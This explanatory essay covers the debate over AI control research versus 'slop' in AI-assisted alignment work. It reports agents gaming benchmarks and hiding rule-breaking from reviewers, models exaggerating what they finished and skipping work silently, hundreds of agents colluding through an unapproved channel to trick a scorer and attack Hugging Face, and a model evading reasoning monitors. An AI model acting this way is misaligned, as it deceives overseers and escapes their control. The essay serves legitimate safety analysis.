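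Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval tends to remove only the errors people notice. AIs may also make mistakes that no human researcher would think to look for. For instance, an AI might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal its purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they deliberately set sabotage aside. They support Wentworth's claim that slop could be catastrophic, but they don't compare its danger with that of scheming.

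### Wentworth's prediction

A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* suggested that once AIs were solving old puzzles in physics or biology, people would know they could produce more than slop. Wentworth answered that he expects the same AIs to make checkable breakthroughs in other fields while producing slop in alignment. He blames training by reward. Human evaluators have predictable biases where they can't verify an answer, and an AI that appeals to those biases will sometimes score higher than one that gives a good answer.

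The commenter thought that an AI as good at alignment as he was would at least know when it was writing slop. Wentworth disagreed. He argued that a language model that can reproduce an expert's work from one prompt may reproduce a mediocre researcher's work from another, without needing to think about what the expert would have written.

Wentworth's prediction about slop is for a world in which language models reach powerful AI without another major breakthrough. His best guess, however, was that powerful AI was still about one breakthrough away, on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. He thought it made much less sense to extrapolate from current AI to whatever followed such a breakthrough.

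### Research by AI agents in 2026

Wentworth expects AIs to do well wherever people can check the result, so only research whose success is hard to measure can test the part of his prediction that matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied work that people can measure. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to build agents that tried to correct ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and comparing the scores.

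A method's score on each benchmark, or standard test, was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that rose from 60 to 80 on a test with a maximum of 100 would therefore score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one and ignoring the others.

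For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's result on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose their own methods. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods and because each winning score was the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4 percent of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored, and excluded those runs. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others had hidden from the automated reviewer that they had broken a rule.

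These results show that people can measure progress on some alignment problems, which Wentworth overlooks when he contrasts alignment with other fields. The results don't test his prediction about the hard problem, because people had already chosen what to measure and the models were far from superintelligent. Chen and colleagues contrast their task with ones that are hard to supervise, such as ELK. They also found that agents trying to improve a single benchmark didn't produce methods that worked more generally, so the choice of measures mattered a great deal.

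Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, came closer to a test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables has changed in character. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

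They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had managed the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, but showed poor scientific judgement. They abandoned reasonable hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues got a similar result when they repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

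So the agents did badly where success was hard to measure, as Wentworth would expect, but their papers didn't fool the experts. The agents' own automated reviewer also never recommended acceptance, over about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats, and Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that they hid or misrepresented results. The papers were bad research, but not the kind Wentworth describes, which persuades the people checking it.

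Still, this is only weak evidence against Wentworth. The graders had spent months on the same questions, an advantage nobody will have when judging a plan to align superintelligence. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. One outside reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts. Because both papers were poor, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the automated reviewer recognised quality or would have rejected any paper.

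Greenblatt, of Redwood, one of Wentworth's opponents, gives a clearer report of persuasive bad work in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, which links to Wentworth's 2025 post. He had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long and difficult tasks. He reported that the models exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. He thinks AIs are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it well, especially when the work is hard to check. He often thought a project was going well and later realised that it wasn't.

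When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that included reproducing a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. If he asked such an AI whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it had not. Asking a separate copy of the AI to review the work helped, but the reviewer's rating could reflect real progress surprisingly poorly. When the AI cheated and exaggerated, it achieved less but its work looked better. On conceptual and writing tasks that were very hard to check, the AIs seemed to barely try.

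Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' tests of their own models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues add that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

Greenblatt's account closely matches what Wentworth describes, though it rests mainly on one person's experience with unusually demanding tasks. It also makes slop and scheming harder to separate. Greenblatt thinks the AIs are trying to appear successful, but out of habits learned from poorly graded training rather than in pursuit of a coherent hidden aim. He warns that the same kind of training could also produce scheming. If he is right, better training might reduce both dangers, and which one is larger would matter less for choosing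 what to work on.

He thought the specific problems he had seen had about a 70 percent chance of being greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance of disappearing almost completely. He expects the faults that are easiest to notice to improve fairly quickly. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't check the answer, and checking may be almost as hard as doing the work.

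## Redwood's replies and the points on which the sides part

Shlegeris accepted most of Wentworth's description of AI control but rejected his conclusion. In his comment under *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he argued that control should make up at least about 20 percent of safety research, because preventing early AIs from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a large scale, is good in almost any future. He thought this was common sense and that anyone who wanted to ignore the problem had the burden of proof.

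The 20 percent is his judgement, and he gave no calculation for it. He said an estimate would need detailed forecasts, for example of whether escaped AIs might force companies to build an uncontrollable superintelligence they would otherwise have put off. Wentworth offered no figure.

Wentworth replied about eight months later, explaining that he had seen little to answer. He had listed many ways things could go wrong without scheming, and he understood Shlegeris to mean that scheming still seemed important. Wentworth expects scheming in early AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth wrote that they had not debated this crux, which was fine because not every debate is worth having.

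That slightly understates what they had said to each other. Elsewhere under the same post, they had at least outlined their reasons in several short comments about scheming. But Shlegeris has not answered the later comment there, and neither man has given probabilities for the possibilities they discussed. The closest thing to a continuation is Greenblatt's post on misaligned behaviour in current AIs, in which he does not address the crux directly.

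### How likely early AI is to scheme

In the short exchange, Shlegeris wrote that Wentworth's position seemed to require that it not matter whether huge numbers of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann were scheming against people. He called that crazy. Wentworth answered that he needed only one of several things to be true:

- The AIs that decide the outcome arrive before there are huge numbers of AIs at von Neumann's level.
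- At that level, something as basic as reading the reasoning an AI writes out still works well enough.
- Such AIs do not scheme by default, or their schemes fail, perhaps because they do not fully cooperate with one another.
- The whole picture is mistaken, because the future will be too strange for present intuitions about scheming to apply.

He thinks these possibilities together are far more probable than the usual scheming story. If each of the four had a 30 percent chance and they were independent, there would be a 76 percent chance that at least one happened. Those numbers are only illustrative, and a reader who gives each possibility 5 percent will side with Shlegeris.

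Shlegeris then pointed out that slop, the danger Wentworth emphasises, is probably much harder to deal with if the AIs are also scheming. Checking a sample of an AI's work can reveal many careless errors, but errors the AI is trying to hide are much harder to find. Wentworth didn't dispute this, but answered that AIs probably won't scheme enough, or competently enough, for scheming to be the main problem. He added that if slop and scheming both stayed at roughly their early 2025 levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle to using AI for alignment research.

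So the disagreement is largely about a forecast, and AI systems have changed since he made it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating with Greenblatt, who was a METR contractor at the time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that the agents coordinated over several days through an unapproved channel. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the channel to help one another cheat on their tasks and that about 700 joined the attack.

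The agents' written reasoning showed that they most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. They worked hard to hide the cheating from it, but Greenblatt reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

The agents' actions were unauthorized and had some features of scheming. The agents deliberately pursued an aim their developer would reject, and they tried to conceal it, though mainly from a program. This was serious, but the investigation did not find the kind of AI that would worry Shlegeris most, one that hides long-term aims from the people in charge of it.

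The incident still weakens one item on Wentworth's list. He had suggested that schemes might fail because AIs would not fully cooperate, but hundreds of agents that were supposed to work separately did cooperate. The incident gives some support to another item, since the investigators could learn the agents' motives by reading their reasoning, at least afterwards. Almost all the evidence comes from the week of 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the question of how well its safeguards had worked. Greenblatt is also a party to the dispute over control, although the finding about deceiving humans hardly favours his side.

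Reading an AI's reasoning may also be becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes while reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes did.

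OpenAI had told the model to evade its monitors, so these results are mostly about its ability to do so and do not show scheming or even unauthorized action. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra kept within its authorized limits better than Sol did, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less of its reasoning could receive fewer flags without behaving any better.

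The 2026 evidence makes Wentworth's dismissal of scheming harder to defend than it was in January 2025. AIs have now cooperated on a large scale against their developer's wishes, and one of the simplest ways to notice such behaviour now works less well. Neither finding shows that scheming is more dangerous than slop.

### What early AI has to achieve

Wentworth assumes that control research is meant to keep early AI safe until people can use it to work out how to align superintelligence. Some commenters who defended control said this was not the goal. One, who works mainly on methods for evaluating AI safety, thought the goal was to build successors at least as trustworthy as humans, and considered this notably easier. Another described an "exit plan" in which people build AIs that are not superintelligent but are good enough to replace every human working on safety, then hand the remaining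 problems over to them.

These AIs would have to pursue human interests even on hard, open-ended tasks, and not conspire against people. They would also have to be wise and do such tasks competently. The second commenter thought that people could make all this substantially more likely without any new research agenda. Shlegeris claimed less for control itself, which he called a tractable way to make the situation safer but not a complete plan.

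A patient can choose a surgeon without knowing how to operate, because she only needs to judge whether the surgeon is honest and skilled. If choosing an AI is similar, the people who build early AI could leave the hard problem unsolved, as long as they could recognise an AI honest and skilled enough to take it over. The plan would then require much less of them than Wentworth supposes.

But patients choose surgeons partly by the results of their past operations, and no AI will have a record of aligning superintelligences. *Training AI to do alignment research*, a February 2025 post that tries to answer this kind of objection, summarises Wentworth's and Yudkowsky's version of it as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People who train an AI to do research they cannot do themselves may get their own bad ideas back. The AI could then be perfectly loyal and still be no good at the task people had handed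 over to it. Requiring the successors to be competent therefore brings back much of the slop problem.

A critic in the comments agreed that stopping at trustworthy, slightly superhuman AIs made the plan much better. But the critic thought each step still involved much unsolved research, and was nervous about trusting AIs enough to stop controlling them. One defender, who works on evaluations, thought scheming might be the main reason that building trustworthy successors turns out to be very hard. That would be a reason to work on scheming even if the aim is to build a successor rather than find a solution.

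Several comments also raised the possibility that companies would use controlled AIs to speed up work on superintelligence at least as much as work on alignment. Alignment research would then go faster but be no closer to finishing before superintelligence arrives. Shlegeris replied that the same objection applies to anything that gives developers more options during that period, though he added that this does not make the objection wrong. His critic answered that the objection applies to most alignment plans that do not include a pause.

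One reader suggested that control would help alignment research more than capabilities research, because scheming AIs would hold back more on safety work than on making AI more capable. Another doubted this, because a superintelligence might destroy the earlier AIs along with everyone else, which would give those AIs their own reasons to want the alignment problem solved. In the first reader's favour, progress in capabilities is usually easier to measure, so an AI would find it harder to hold back there unnoticed. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about which effect was larger.

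Besides control, Redwood's researchers have urged companies to hold off on building wildly superintelligent AI for as long as weaker systems can do the critical work. The successor plan depends on companies following that advice, at least for a while, because the successors can hardly take over safety work if their developer has already moved on to superintelligence. A rushed developer is the least likely to wait, and might adopt cheap control measures, use them to get more work out of its AIs, and go straight to building superintelligence.

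### How to divide the effort

Wentworth's two-stage model has no numbers, so one commenter added some. People must first survive early AI, with a risk of p₁, and then superintelligence, with a risk of p₂. Their chance of surviving both is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

The commenter set the first risk at 10 percent, within the range that Wentworth considers sensible for successful scheming by early AI, and the second at 99 percent. This gives a survival chance of 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 percent. An extra billion dollars for control halves the first risk to 5 percent and raises survival to 0.95 percent. The same money spent on alignment lowers the second risk to 98 percent and raises survival to 1.8 percent. Alignment therefore adds 0.9 percentage points, 18 times the 0.05 that control adds.

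Lowering a risk from 99 to 98 percent doubles the chance of surviving that stage, from 1 to 2 percent, while lowering a risk from 10 to 5 percent raises the chance of survival only from 90 to 95 percent.

The comparison depends heavily on the size of the second risk. The commenter assumed that each extra billion roughly doubles the odds of surviving the stage it is spent on. The table keeps the first risk at 10 percent and applies the same rule to lower values of the second.

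| Risk from superintelligence | Survival with no extra money | With a billion for control | With a billion for alignment | Alignment's gain compared with control's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% | 1.8% | 18 times |
| 50% | 45% | 47.4% | 60% | about 6 times |
| 20% | 72% | 75.8% | 80% | about 2 times |
| 10% | 81% | 85.3% | 85.3% | equal |

The commenter concluded that both fields deserve billions, since even the smaller gain would be worth the price, and presented this as the opposite of Wentworth's conclusion. It is the opposite if money is unlimited, but the same example strongly favours Wentworth if the budget is limited. Someone who started from risks of 10 and 99 percent and spent one billion at a time would give the first ten billion to alignment before control became the better use of the money.

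All of this makes the large assumption that the two fields are equally neglected and equally tractable. Wentworth complains that hardly anyone knows how to make progress on the hard problem, while Shlegeris recommends control partly because people can make progress on it. If a billion dollars lowered the second risk only from 99 to about 98.94 percent, the two gains would be equal. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish that reduction from one of a full percentage point.

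The model also treats the stages as separate, and Shlegeris's point about slop suggests they are not. Suppose the billion spent on control also stopped AIs from sabotaging alignment research, lowering the second risk to 98.5 percent. Survival would rise to about 1.4 percent, and spending on control would achieve more than half the gain in survival that spending on alignment does, instead of an eighteenth. How much money control deserves therefore depends a good deal on the earlier crux about scheming.

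Another commenter argued that control could be five or ten times less important than dealing with slop and still be a necessary part of any plan that works. This argument is weaker than it appears. People do have to get through both stages, but if the risk at the first is 10 percent, they will probably get through it even without control.

Someone else asked why Wentworth had singled out control, since his list of failures would threaten most other kinds of safety research too. Wentworth agreed that several other fields have the same problems to some extent, and left them for another discussion. His argument against control therefore doesn't support moving its funding to just any other safety research. The 18-fold advantage in the commenter's model likewise applies only to work that actually lowers the risk from superintelligence.

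A few people also objected to control on moral grounds. One feared that control could mean watching and coercing vast numbers of AIs that did not want to work for people, and was unwilling to accept this for a plan that probably wouldn't succeed. A defender of control replied that their preferred methods seemed wrong only if it is wrong to frustrate an AI's wish to take over. They also thought people should try to learn what such AIs want and pay them for their work.

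### Whether partial safety gives false comfort

Wentworth worries that slop will falsely persuade people that they can handle stronger AI. This could happen without any accident or near miss. A company might use its AIs for a year without trouble, receive from them a persuasive plan for aligning superintelligence, and believe the plan partly because the year went well.

Others have argued that control could make people complacent by preventing the accidents that would alarm them. A commenter on Wentworth's post raised this as a hesitation about control, without opposing the work. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued it more fully in *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* in March 2025, which he had drafted before Wentworth's post appeared. He called the argument mostly a guess about how events would go.

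Kulveit argues that if alignment is going well, control makes little difference. If alignment is failing, he thinks the world's many existing defenses against takeover by a single agent would stop most of the AIs that control would have stopped. These defenses would work only after a moderately large public accident, which might frighten governments and companies into acting. If a company instead stops the AI internally, he expects the public to hear only that the company's safety systems worked as designed.

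He compares control to a dam that holds back the floods expected every one, five or ten years but not the one expected every fifty. People feel safe and build near the river, so the largest flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He also points to aviation, where governments often waited until people had died to act on dangers already known in the industry.

The writer of a long reply under the post thought few accidents could serve as the kind of warning he had in mind. Such an accident would have to be one that control would have prevented, cause a strong public response, and carry little risk of takeover. The replier argued that an AI seriously seeking power would avoid obvious damage until it had a good chance of winning, and that much of the harm it could do inside a company would go unnoticed unless somebody was looking for it. On this view, looking for misbehaviour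 produces more evidence of danger than waiting for an escape. Kulveit answered that it matters who gets the evidence, since a company's safety team may know about a danger that the public never hears of.

Another reader objected that the argument meant standing by while a medium-sized catastrophe happened. Kulveit replied that he was not asking anyone to create accidents. The reader had not meant that, and repeated that declining to build a dam for people who already live by the river is also a choice.

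A reader who returned to Wentworth's post a year later suggested that controlled AIs could reduce complacency. Those stronger than the first useful AIs but weaker than superintelligence might produce evidence that convinces people racing ahead is dangerous, which would make them more cautious. Control would help somewhat by allowing more of this research to be done in time. The reader conceded that people might be less cautious if control worked well but nobody produced convincing evidence than if an AI had visibly escaped control and was causing trouble.

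The Hugging Face attack resembles the kind of accident Kulveit hoped would serve as a warning, since it reached an outside company and became public. His critic had not expected public accidents until it was too late, so the attack is evidence against that forecast, although these agents were pursuing high test scores rather than power.

OpenAI held back some of its work after the attack. In August 2026 it wrote that some training and evaluation of Astra met its new security requirements, but that a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until they did too. It was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first. This response went further than Kulveit expected from incidents that companies catch privately, and it fits his view that visible trouble changes behaviour. But OpenAI justified its strictest safeguards by saying that Astra might have critical hacking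 abilities, so the attack may not have been the only cause. It was releasing the model by 3 September.

The episode also partly supports the critic. The attack alone showed only that AI agents had broken into a company. Investigators learned what the agents were trying to do, and how many had worked together, by going through about 1,300 records of their activity. Without that work, an observer could easily have mistaken the attack for an attempt to steal the answers to a test.
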